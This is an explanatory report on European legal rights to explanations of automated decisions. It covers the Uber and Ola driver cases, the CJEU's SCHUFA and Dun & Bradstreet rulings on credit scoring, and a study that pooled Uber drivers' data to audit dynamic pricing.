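Unlike a regulator's fine, the penalty was payable to the drivers, so they could have received a substantial sum. It is unclear whether Uber paid it, appealed, or supplied the explanation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in a database on platform work, lists the penalty ruling as the latest development. WIE International, a non-profit foundation, has since started a class action against Uber under Article 22, but the extract from its summons, *Uittreksel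 van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, concerns pay and the allocation of trips.

There is no sign that these rulings got the drivers their accounts back. The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to provide information, which the drivers could use to challenge the closures. By October 2023, three years after the case began, the two drivers had proved that Uber broke the law and were owed money because it had failed to explain itself, but they still did not know enough to answer the accusation of fraud.

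### The default judgment that ordered reinstatement

Another group of drivers had won a much stronger order with almost no opposition. On 24 February 2021, two weeks before the four drivers lost their case, the same District Court ordered Uber to restore the accounts of six others (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1415, case C/13/696010 / HA ZA 21-81). Five of the six were British and one was Dutch, according to UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong* (2021). Some reports, including the UK Human Rights Blog's, confuse the two groups.

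The court declared that Uber had closed the accounts through solely automated decisions, annulled those decisions, and gave Uber one week to reverse them. It also awarded €3,536.89 in costs. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reported €150,000 in fines and compensation, while UNLEASH reported more than €100,000 in compensation.

The drivers won because Uber did not appear in court. In that situation, a court can accept the claim without examining both sides' evidence. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process court says* reports that Uber called the judgment "automatic and not considered" and said it had learned of the case only in April because the drivers' lawyers had not followed the proper procedure. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told ITV News that bailiffs had served the summons and the judgment at Uber's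 Amsterdam headquarters, and that he had warned Uber before suing.

Uber announced that it would contest the judgment, but it is unclear how that challenge ended or whether any of the six drove for Uber again. Because Uber had not defended itself, the judgment is weak evidence of how it made its decisions, and even weaker evidence of how a court would have ruled if Uber had done so. The same court found for Uber in the contested case two weeks later, which suggests that the six drivers might have lost.

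One of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla, obtained a remedy elsewhere. Uber's app had detected two attempts to log in to his account from different devices in places far apart, and Uber accused him of sharing the account, which he denied. Uber closed the account on 27 September 2020 and informed Transport for London, which licenses the city's private hire drivers. In October, Transport for London told him that he was no longer "fit and proper" to hold a licence. He then lost his work with other apps, including Bolt.

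Abdalla appealed to a London magistrates' court, which ordered Transport for London in April 2021 to restore his licence. The chair of the bench criticised the agency's willingness to accept what Uber had provided and concluded that "no investigation has taken place". Abdalla won without an explanation of Uber's software because the magistrates could examine what Transport for London had done to justify taking his licence. The ruling did not reopen his Uber account, but it removed the legal obstacle to working for other companies.

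### When a score is itself the decision

In December 2023, the CJEU gave people another way to show that a decision is automated. It held in C-634/21, a case about a loan refused to OQ, that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it.

In a March 2023 opinion quoted in Zwenne's later slides, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe argued that the score generally determines in advance whether the bank will grant the loan, so the bank's own decision is little more than a formality. The Advocate General gives the Court independent advice before it rules, and here the Court reached the same conclusion. If it had looked only at the bank's final step, an employee who glanced at the score before clicking "refuse" might have been enough to take the whole process outside Article 22.

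In the Uber case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human review and found it insufficient. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a court can instead examine how strongly the later decision depends on the software's output. Both tests can lead to the same result, but they require different evidence. A driver needs to know what the reviewers did in a particular case to meet the first test, while knowing how often reviewers overrule the software would help with the second.

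A blocked driver could argue that Uber's fraud signal plays the same role as the credit score. The Court of Appeal had already found that Uber profiled the drivers by using software to evaluate their reliability and behaviour. If the risk team almost always closes an account after a signal, the signal might count as the decision even though two employees approve the closure. This argument might have helped the third driver in the Amsterdam case, who had been interviewed. The court could still have asked whether the interview was ever likely to change the outcome.

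The comparison has limits. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the Court worried that neither would be able or obliged to explain the refusal. Uber runs both the software and the review, so it has all the information and cannot claim that another company holds it. A court might therefore decide that the usual test of human involvement is enough. The SCHUFA ruling also doesn't settle how strongly a score must influence a decision in cases unlike OQ's, where a low score almost always led to a refusal.

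Figures on how often reviewers overrule the software would also need careful interpretation. If a program flags 1,000 drivers and reviewers clear 20 of them, the reviewers may be approving whatever the program suggests, or the program may be right 98% of the time. An auditor could find out by re-examining a sample of the cases, or by adding cases with known errors and checking whether the reviewers notice. A single driver can do neither, and companies do not readily publish figures on overruled decisions or software errors. In 2021, Uber would not tell ITV News how many drivers it had dismissed for failing its identity checks or how often the technology made mistakes, though it insisted that a human examined every automated decision before a deactivation.

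### Proving automation without seeing the process

Under both tests, a driver must show that a decision was solely automated before they can obtain an explanation of it. But the facts needed to show this are part of what the driver is asking the company to explain.

The problem comes from how the Court of Appeal read Article 15(1)(h). The provision requires an explanation "at least" for Article 22 decisions. The court accepted that the Dutch text, taken literally, could also cover partly automated decisions. It chose the narrower reading because of the English and French versions and European regulators' guidelines on automated decisions. Metikoš replies that the English and French texts can be read broadly too, and that the guidelines do not rule out a wider right. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for such an explanation even though the decision was not fully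 automated.

The Austrian approach would remove the circular problem, because a driver could ask about the software without proving anything about the human review. Metikoš prefers this approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The counterargument is that companies use software in many decisions, so a duty to explain all of it could be very broad. Metikoš still finds the court's reading understandable, given how badly the provision is drafted.

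The heavier duty to give reasons that the Court of Appeal placed on Uber reduces the problem but does not remove it. Drivers can start with what they know themselves, such as whether anyone contacted them before the closure, whether the message described specific behaviour, and whether they had a chance to reply. The company must then answer in detail. Three of the four drivers won on appeal this way. A driver who does not know to dispute the company's account can still lose the way all four did in 2021.

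On 15 March 2023, three weeks before the Uber appeal ruling, the Amsterdam District Court had gone further in a case a foundation brought against Facebook Ireland. It held that Facebook had to prove it had properly informed its users. Normally, whoever asserts a fact in a Dutch civil case must prove it. The court found that the GDPR departs from this rule because it requires companies to be able to demonstrate their compliance. It also noted that Facebook held most of the relevant information, much as the Court of Appeal later said of Uber.

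The difference matters when the evidence is still unclear after both sides have presented it. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, the company wins if it has given a sufficiently detailed answer and the driver cannot disprove it. If courts extended the Facebook approach to Article 22, the company would lose unless it proved that a human had really been involved. However, the Facebook ruling was about the duty to inform users, and the Court of Appeal did not apply that ruling to automated decisions.

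Drivers can also look for evidence in what the company has published. According to BDK Advokati, during the period that the Court of Appeal examined, Uber stated in its privacy notice that it used automated decision-making to deactivate users found to have engaged in fraud. Such a notice does not prove how Uber closed any particular account, but a driver can quote it if the company later says that humans make all such decisions, and the company then has to explain the difference.

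A driver can also ask for the personal data behind the decision, as two of the drivers successfully did in March 2021. These data might include the trips that set off the signal and any notes the reviewers made. An empty file, or notes that only repeat the signal, would be evidence that the review was superficial. The company may claim that it deleted the notes or never made any, but either claim would make it harder to show that its staff investigated the case thoroughly.

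Companies can respond to these rulings by improving the review or by only making it look better. If Uber had spoken to all four drivers, all four might have lost their claim to an explanation, as the third driver did. A conversation with someone who can reverse the decision may help an honest driver more than a list of weighted factors. But the driver can make little use of that conversation without knowing which trips looked suspicious and why, and under the Court of Appeal's reading, the company does not have to explain the software once the human involvement is real.

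## Explanations of pay, job allocation and scores

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided two further cases on 4 April 2023, the same day it ruled on the deactivated drivers. In one, six British drivers wanted Uber to explain how its software allocates trips, sets fares and calculates ratings (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796). In the other, three drivers wanted information about the scores Ola kept on them (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804). Uber could not plausibly claim that an employee reviews every fare, so human involvement was less of an obstacle for the drivers than in the deactivation case. According to WageIndicator, the court had to decide whether the software affected drivers significantly, whether an exception let Uber withhold the information, and how Uber should answer.

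### What the drivers asked for and what the courts ordered

In the first round, in March 2021, the District Court refused most of the Uber drivers' requests, according to BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*. Even requests for named categories of data could fail. The Ola drivers asked for customer transactions, cancelled and accepted bookings, and GPS data, but WageIndicator reports that they had not made clear enough that the Ola app didn't already show them this data. It therefore helps drivers who want raw records to check the app first and specify what is missing.

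Requests about a particular score or deduction were more successful. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* covers the 2021 orders. Much of the detail for 2023 comes from the drivers' lawyer and campaigners, whose statements appear in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

| System | What drivers wanted to know | What the courts ordered |
|---|---|---|
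| Uber's ride matching | How the software shares out trips among waiting drivers | 2023: explain the automated decisions and profiling behind the allocation |
| Uber's upfront pricing | How the software arrives at a fare before the trip | 2023: explain how pricing uses drivers' data and profiling |
| Uber's ratings | How Uber determines a driver's average | 2021: disclose the rating for each trip without identifying the passenger. 2023: explain the logic |
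| Ola's fraud probability score | What goes into the score and what Ola does with it | 2021: give access to the data behind it. 2023: explain its use in allocating work and fares |
| Ola's earning profile | The same | The same |
| Ola's automatic deductions | Why Ola docked pay for rides it judged invalid | 2021: state the main criteria and the role of each |

Gellert and colleagues (EU Law Analysis blog, 2021) described the order on deductions as the first court order requiring an organisation to explain the logic of a fully automated decision.

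Upfront pricing was harder to fit under Article 22, because a fare that is 50p too low hardly affects anyone significantly. The Court of Appeal considered the system "taken as a whole". Uber applies it to every passenger, so it makes "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" for the driver's income. A driver who loses 50p on each of 40 trips a week loses about £1,000 a year. The reasoning seems right, but it makes the rights in Article 22(3) hard to apply. The driver is entitled to human intervention and to contest the decision, but no company could review each fare by hand. A driver would have to contest the pricing rule or a long run of fares, and an explanation of one fare is little help with either.

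The court required information complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Metikoš contrasts this with the view of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who argued in 2017 that Article 15(1)(h) covers only a system's general workings, which a company could describe before making any decision. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, which is part of its introductory text. Other scholars replied that people cannot contest a decision if they do not understand its grounds, and the court seems to have agreed.

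It also ordered the companies to disclose the internal profiles and performance tags they attached to drivers, according to TaxiPoint. Platforms leave out this material more often than any other when they answer access requests. Uber had one month to comply or face a penalty.

Uber responded publicly that the rulings concerned only "a few specific drivers" deactivated between 2018 and 2020. It is unclear what either company then told the drivers about pay or job allocation. The later collective claim against Uber suggests that drivers' organisations did not consider the question of pay settled.

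### What the CJEU required in Dun & Bradstreet

The Dutch rulings do not bind courts in other countries, but the CJEU's judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22 does. It arose from the dispute between Dun & Bradstreet Austria and CK, the customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. The court in Vienna that heard her second case had a demanding view of what she should receive. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, lists the items:

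- the data that the agency had processed to form each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals matter because a scoring system may sort data into bands. If every income from €1,500 to €2,000 earns the same points, a €100 error changes the score only if it moves the person into another band. The Vienna court also wanted CK to have a list of other people's scores for comparison.

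The referring court sent its questions to the CJEU in February 2022 and waited three years for the answer, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The language versions of the GDPR describe "meaningful information" in different ways, and the CJEU treated them as complementary. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains a real right to an explanation, because people need the information to express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, not just give a general account of how it scores people.

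A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent-ECL, 2025) says the explanation must tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but the CJEU wrote only that this "could in particular be appropriate".

Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. CDBF considers it a good method and cites a 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. It is attractive because a company can state what would have changed the result without revealing how the rest of the model works.

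### One credit score explained in three ways

An invented example shows how much the form of the explanation matters. Suppose an agency calculates a score from three inputs:

score = 60 + (0.25 × months at current address) − (4 × credit enquiries in the past year) − (20 × missed payments)

A lender refuses everyone who scores below 50. Anna has lived at her address for 40 months, has made two credit enquiries and has never missed a payment. She should score 60 + 10 − 8 = 62. But the agency has recorded a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name, so her score is 42 and the lender refuses her.

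If the agency sends Anna the formula and her score, she can enter her own figures, get 62 and see that the two scores differ. One missed payment would explain the 20-point gap, but so would five extra enquiries. This check works fairly well, but only because the formula has three inputs and she knows the true value of each. She could not calculate her score from hundreds of inputs, some of them about groups of similar people.

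A list of factors would be easier to read. It might show that the agency considers payment history, credit enquiries and time at the current address, in that order of importance. The list would be accurate, but Anna could do nothing with it because it would give her no reason to suspect that her payment record is wrong.

A counterfactual could reveal the error by showing Anna that, without the missed payment, she would have scored 62 and the lender would have accepted her. But the agency could just as truthfully tell her that she would have reached 50 if she had made no credit enquiries, or if she had lived at her address for 72 months. Either answer would leave the false entry undiscovered, and Anna might decide to apply for less credit in future. Whoever chooses the counterfactual therefore has considerable control over what the person can contest.

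Anna would be helped most by a list of the values in her file and the effect of each, such as "missed payments: 1, minus 20 points". The Vienna court's list comes close to this. The CJEU's test can also support a request for this information, because it requires that a person be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

Even that would not show whether the rule is fair. People who move often for work may repay as reliably as anyone else, and only repayment records from many borrowers could show that the agency is wrong to mark them down. Anna also has to trust that the agency is describing the calculation it actually used. CK had reason to doubt this, because the information she received showed a very good credit standing.

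### Who decides what stays secret

Uber and Ola cited trade secrecy in the data-access cases too, and the Court of Appeal again refused to accept this as a reason to withhold everything.

Under the CJEU's ruling, the authority or court that receives the disputed material weighs the company's interest against the person's. The person must still receive some information. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* discusses how the ruling treated section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act, which generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that national law may not decide the outcome of the balancing in advance in this way.

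In Anna's case, the agency would show a judge the formula. The judge might let the agency keep the exact numbers secret but order it to disclose her recorded values and their order of importance. That would let her find the false entry while revealing little to competitors.

Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI, arguing that it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. The criticism of the procedure is fair, because a driver may have to start a case before anyone independent looks at the material, and then argue about documents that only the company and the judge have seen. The procedure is still better than letting the company alone decide what is secret.

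The two sides have different readers in mind for technical information. A formula would confuse most drivers, but a statistician working for their union could test it against thousands of trips. The CJEU ruled that a company cannot give a formula in place of a plain explanation. CDBF reads the judgment to mean that a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, which leaves some room to argue that it must in a particular case.

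### What Uber tells drivers without being asked

Like Wolt, Uber publishes a description of its systems. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025* (2025) covers matching, pricing, fraud detection and deactivation in Europe.

Uber explains that its matching software takes into account who is online nearby, the type of trip and vehicle, local conditions and special requirements such as airport queues. Location matters most, measured by travel time rather than straight-line distance. The software optimises across all current trips, so it may offer a driver a passenger who is not the closest. It also takes into account whether a match would reduce waiting and empty driving, and whether the driver is likely to get another request after drop-off. This gives drivers a possible innocent explanation for a common complaint, that a nearby passenger went to somebody else.

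In its report, Uber gives no weights for the factors it lists and does not explain whether a driver's rating affects the offers they receive. A driver whose offers fell by a third in March could not use the report to tell whether more drivers had come online, passengers had stayed at home or the software had changed. The Court of Appeal requires a company to disclose the factors and their weights, and the CJEU requires it to explain which data it used and how. The report meets neither standard. This is not a breach, because Uber did not write the report to answer an access request. Uber would be in breach if it sent the report in place of an individual explanation that it owed.

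Uber lists time, distance, demand, expected traffic and trends at the destination as pricing factors. It states that fares are "not personalised" and that the software does not use personal characteristics such as gender or ethnicity, or details such as the type of phone or its battery level. These commitments are useful because others can test them. But the wording does not rule out every use of a driver's own history, such as which offers they accepted before. In 2023, the Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain precisely how pricing used drivers' data and profiling.

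In 2021, Uber began showing drivers in Warsaw a trip's start and end postcodes and estimated earnings before they accepted it. Uber reports that the share of requests that ended in a completed trip then fell significantly compared with Kraków, where it had not made the change. It concludes that such information works best alongside pricing that makes unattractive trips pay more. The result can also support the drivers' case, because it suggests that they had been accepting trips they would have declined if they had known the terms.

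In the report's example of fraud detection, the software may flag an account for a faked location if the driver's GPS position suddenly jumps across the city. Uber states that its reviewers then receive "clear explanations of what triggered the flag". So Uber can already produce reasons for an individual decision, at least for its staff. It adds that drivers are notified of the reason for a deactivation and can often appeal in the app, but it does not say that they see the reviewer's explanation. Uber may want to keep some details from fraudsters. The report contains no figures on how many flags were wrong or how many appeals succeeded.

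### How courts have applied the ruling

The main rulings since February 2025 come from Germany and Austria and concern credit scores. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade body about the agencies' duties within two weeks of the CJEU's judgment. LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, held in April that an agency must explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy was no defence. It also accepted that a person can claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque scoring causes. Other German courts have let agencies keep their weights secret.

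PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the fullest application, in the case of OQ, the loan applicant behind the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling. OQ applied for €5,000 in July 2018. SCHUFA gave the lender a score of 85.96% for OQ, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. When OQ asked why, SCHUFA sent general information about the types of data it uses. Hesse's data protection authority considered this sufficient in June 2020.

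In late 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden disagreed. It held that SCHUFA must:

- identify the data it actually used and why they help predict repayment
- state whether data about the neighbourhood played a part
- rank the factors, starting with the most influential
- explain how changes in the data would have altered the score
- explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk.

SCHUFA may keep its formula and the make-up of its comparison groups secret. The court gave little weight to the company's claim to further secrecy, partly because SCHUFA had already announced a new score with published rules. The explanation the court required is close to the one that would have helped Anna, and the ruling shows that a court can require such an explanation without making the company publish its model.

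The judgment did not itself give OQ the explanation. It requires the Hessian authority to act against SCHUFA but lets the authority choose how, according to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce that summarised the court's press release. The court also allowed an appeal. More than seven years after the refusal, OQ had established a breach but was still waiting for the regulator to enforce the right.

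Many people never get to dispute the content of an explanation. In July 2025, the Munich Higher Regional Court considered a claim against automated scoring in general. *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (OLG München, 2025) records that such a claim fails unless the claimant describes a decision that was based mainly on the score.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), reached the same conclusion in June 2026. A man had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. The data protection authority and a lower court both found that the agency owed him an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's judgment because it had not established whether anybody had made a concrete decision about him based on the score. The court held that the mere possibility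 of such a decision was not enough, and described this as settled case law. Austria therefore no longer follows the broader reading of the explanation right that its data protection authority adopted in 2020 and that Metikoš preferred.

This limit is reasonable because if nobody has relied on a score, there is no decision to contest, and the person can still request the score itself as personal data. But people often do not know what a shop or lender did with a score. The mail-order company might have refused payment by instalments automatically, or might have used another agency's figures. The customer would have to find this out from the company before asking the agency for an explanation. This is easier for drivers, because the platform that calculates their score also uses it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice leaned the same way as this limit at a hearing in June 2026, according to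 Ad Hoc News (2026), and set its ruling for 21 October. It is unclear whether the ruling followed that view.

SCHUFA's new score may do more for the average applicant than any of these judgments. It uses twelve factors instead of more than 250 possible ones. PwC Legal's list of the twelve includes the number of credit cards, the age of the oldest account and recent credit enquiries. Each factor is worth a published number of points, so people can calculate their own scores, which makes this a version of Anna's formula that most people can use. SCHUFA announced the score in April 2025, two months after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but it was under pressure from several sources, so it is hard to say how much the ruling contributed.

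CK's case went back to the Vienna court. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled, or whether CK has received an explanation she could use to check why Dun & Bradstreet considered her unable to pay €10 a month.

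## Pooling workers' data to audit a platform

A driver who suspects that the whole pay system has got worse needs to compare many drivers' earnings before and after it changed. Researchers can attempt this comparison if hundreds of drivers obtain their files and combine them.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They know of only one earlier large audit of an algorithm that relied on access requests, a German campaign about SCHUFA's credit scores. They wanted to find out what happened to drivers when Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023 and reached the rest of the UK by that summer. Before then, Uber kept a fixed percentage of the passenger's fare, at first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, its software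 sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, so Uber's share varies from trip to trip.

### How Worker Info Exchange gathered the files

The researchers found the drivers through Worker Info Exchange, which made the access requests for them. Its director, James Farrar, is a former Uber driver who campaigned successfully for the company's British drivers to be treated as workers, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. The study used responses that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024. Uber's files go back years, so the researchers had data on at least 100,000 trips for every year from 2016.

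Two of the researchers regularly worked in the organisation's office over two years, and drivers helped decide what to measure. At a workshop with 15 drivers, many complained that Uber had removed the passenger's fare from their weekly statements. Some had asked passengers what they paid, which Uber has since banned. One found that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Others said they spent more time waiting because Uber had recruited so many new drivers.

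Worker Info Exchange has a direct stake in the findings. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) lists a ban on dynamic pay among the group's demands, and the group's sister foundation has since sued Uber over the same pay system. The BBC reports that the group commissioned the study, while Binns and colleagues describe a partnership and say an Oxford research programme funded them. They have published their code and data, so others can repeat the calculations but not the recruitment of participants.

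### From a folder of files to a rate of pay

Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. The researchers wrote a program to clean and join these tables, and ran it on a dedicated laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office. Before any data went to Oxford, the program removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code. Worker Info Exchange could trace the code back to the driver, but the researchers could not.

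The researchers then had to match each passenger's fare to the driver's payment. The two were in separate tables with no shared trip number, so the researchers paired them by time. The meaning of a field called "original fare" had also changed. Individual drivers confirmed that it held the passenger's fare until February 2022. For the next year it held something else, which the researchers might have mistaken for the fare without the drivers' help. It held the passenger's fare again once dynamic pricing began. Because of this gap, the study has no figures for Uber's share in the twelve months just before dynamic pricing.

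Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021.

In a hypothetical trip, a driver waits 20 minutes for an offer, drives 10 minutes to the pickup and carries the passenger for 30 minutes. The passenger pays £30 and the driver receives £21.

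- Uber's share is (30 − 21) ÷ 30, or 30%. Under the old 25% commission the driver would have received £22.50.
- On Uber's definition, the driver worked 40 minutes and earned £31.50 an hour.
- On the tribunal's definition, the driver worked 60 minutes and earned £21 an hour.

If the wait grows from 20 minutes to 32, the tribunal's rate falls to £17.50 an hour. Uber's rate stays at £31.50 however long the driver waits. Both rates, like the study's figures, are before fuel, insurance and the cost of the car.

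Uber's share also depends on whether it is calculated from the full fare or from what the passenger paid after discounts. If the passenger in this example had a £3 discount, Uber would keep only £6, or 22% of the £27 paid. Uber leaves such discounts out of its share when it reports weekly averages to drivers. Binns and colleagues use the full fare, reasoning that it shows what Uber thinks the trip is worth.

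### What changed after dynamic pricing

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, tribunal's definition, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, Uber's definition, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour that a driver was on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

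Between the year before dynamic pricing and the year after, hourly pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition but by only 3% on Uber's. Together, the two measures imply that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on a job in the first year and 53% in the second. So roughly four-fifths of the 14% fall came from longer waiting, and the rest from lower pay for time spent on jobs. In most months since 2023, drivers in the study spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

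The mean share did not change, but the shares on individual trips became much more varied. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Fewer than half of the drivers (46%) still kept an average of 75% or more of the fare.

The amount Uber kept per hour, before costs other than drivers' pay, rose by 38%. This could happen even if its mean share of each fare did not change. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. The 38% still probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing, because the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was only 20% for the first of those years. Binns and colleagues also do not mention adjusting this figure for inflation, as they do for hourly pay.

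They also found that where Uber took a larger share, fares per minute were higher and drivers' pay per minute was lower. Binns told the BBC that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The data support a weaker claim, that drivers no longer automatically earn more when passengers pay more, as they did under the fixed commission. Uber's share is calculated from the fare, so if a driver earns £20 on every trip and fares vary between £25 and £35, the share will always be largest on the expensive trips. Similarly, trips with low pay will tend to be among those where Uber's share is large.

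The researchers had monthly records covering both years for 114 drivers. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, although this drop is 8% and the one across all drivers is 14%. Inflation may explain the discrepancy, since only the figures for all drivers are adjusted for it. The drivers whose pay rose had worked similar hours and had similar experience to the rest, but accepted a slightly higher proportion of the trips they were offered.

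### Did pay become less predictable?

Experienced drivers know roughly what a trip across town at five o'clock should pay. The researchers tested whether dynamic pricing had made this knowledge useless by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in another. The models used more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, 0 means they were no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means they were worse.

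A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023, when dynamic pricing began. But one trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so drivers could probably learn the new patterns if Uber kept the system unchanged for long enough.

The researchers conclude that experience from before dynamic pricing had lost much of its value, but some of their results do not fit this. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pricing had overturned the old patterns, those models should have failed too. The score of −54 might instead come from a variable whose meaning changed, as the "original fare" field did in February 2022 and again a year later. If that field was among the 60 variables, the low score may reflect Uber's record-keeping more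 than its prices. The drivers may still be right, since trips of the same length now pay different amounts, but this test only weakly supports their complaint.

### What a before-and-after comparison can prove

The 258 drivers are a small share of the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK. They all chose to take part, and drivers with a grievance are more likely to join a campaign that requests data. The researchers compared the sample's age and sex with other sources and found it slightly younger. In the sample, 58% were under 40, compared with 32% of all private hire drivers licensed in London and 52% of drivers in a 2019 study that used Uber's own records.

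Comparing the same drivers over time removes part of this bias. A driver who always earned little, perhaps because of where they live, will have earned little in both years. The comparison does not help if drivers joined because their pay had just fallen, since the sample would then include too many drivers whose pay fell.

Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. For example, if Uber had kept its old commission but recruited thousands of new drivers, drivers would probably have waited longer and earned less per hour. They could still blame Uber, but the pricing software would not be the cause.

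Brave New Europe's *Uber, drivers and data* reports an analysis of one Geneva driver's file, in which waiting rose from 35.4% of the driver's time in 2019 to 81% in 2020. The pandemic began that year, and in July Uber began letting drivers raise or lower their own rate, which affected their chances of getting a job. The file is not enough to separate the effects of the two. The analysts also had to estimate how long the driver had left Uber's app open while working for other platforms. The British figures could have the same problem, because time counted as unpaid waiting on Uber may have been spent carrying a passenger for Bolt.

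Uber's staggered rollout might provide better evidence. London drivers had dynamic pricing some months before drivers elsewhere in the UK. If pay fell first in London, and in other cities only after the system reached them, a national change in demand would be a much less likely explanation. Most of the drivers in the study worked in London, so this comparison would require more files from other cities.

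The evidence on Uber's share of fares is stronger than the evidence on pay. Uber's commission went from fixed to variable when dynamic pricing began, and a change in demand or traffic could not have caused that by itself.

### Uber's objections

Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said that drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip, and that its average share over a week had been stable for several years. In a fuller statement reported by TaxiPoint, Uber added that British drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier.

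Uber has a point about its average share, because the study also found a mean of 25%. The BBC reported that Uber's commission had risen from about 25% to 29% and did not explain that this was the median. But a stable average doesn't help a driver if Uber takes more than that share on most of their trips.

Total earnings can rise because more people drive, or because they drive for longer, while each earns less per hour, so the £1 billion is not evidence against the finding on hourly pay. Nor is the offer on the screen, which shows the driver's pay but not the passenger's fare, and cannot show how long the driver will wait for the next offer. Uber has every driver's records, so it could settle much of the dispute by publishing average pay per logged-in hour before and after the change.

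### Audits that did not use access rights

Workers in the United States have no general equivalent of Article 15, so researchers there have relied on what workers can see for themselves. *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Shipt Calculator, a tool that let Shipt's grocery delivery workers submit their pay data and see the combined results. The researchers Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland used the data to investigate a new, opaque pay formula and found that it affected workers' pay unevenly, much as dynamic pricing did in the Oxford study.

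This method is quicker than an access request and gives the company no chance to withhold anything. But it captures only what the app shows workers, whereas Uber's files contained passenger fares that drivers could not see. A related American project, FairFare, collects drivers' data to estimate Uber's share of fares. According to Binns and colleagues, FairFare influenced a Colorado law that makes platforms tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it.

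In Italy, the digital rights project Tracking Exposed recorded the data that Glovo's courier app sent from the phone and found that it transmitted couriers' locations even outside working hours. Italy's data protection authority later fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary. The file a courier gets by requesting their own data might never reveal this tracking, because the company decides what to put in it. But recording an app's traffic cannot show how the software on the company's servers assigns orders and sets their pay.

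### From the audit to a collective claim

In November 2025, WIE International, the Dutch foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, sent Uber a letter before action, a formal demand that precedes a lawsuit, telling it to stop using dynamic pay. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), an invitation to its members, cites the Oxford findings in support and asks unions to help collect data from more countries.

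Others have stated the findings more strongly than the study did. ETUC writes that 82% of "longer-serving" drivers earn less, which matches the study's 93 out of 114. Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber's algorithmic pay systems* changes this to 82% of UK drivers. Both write that Uber's commission "often" exceeds 50%, but the study found this on some trips.

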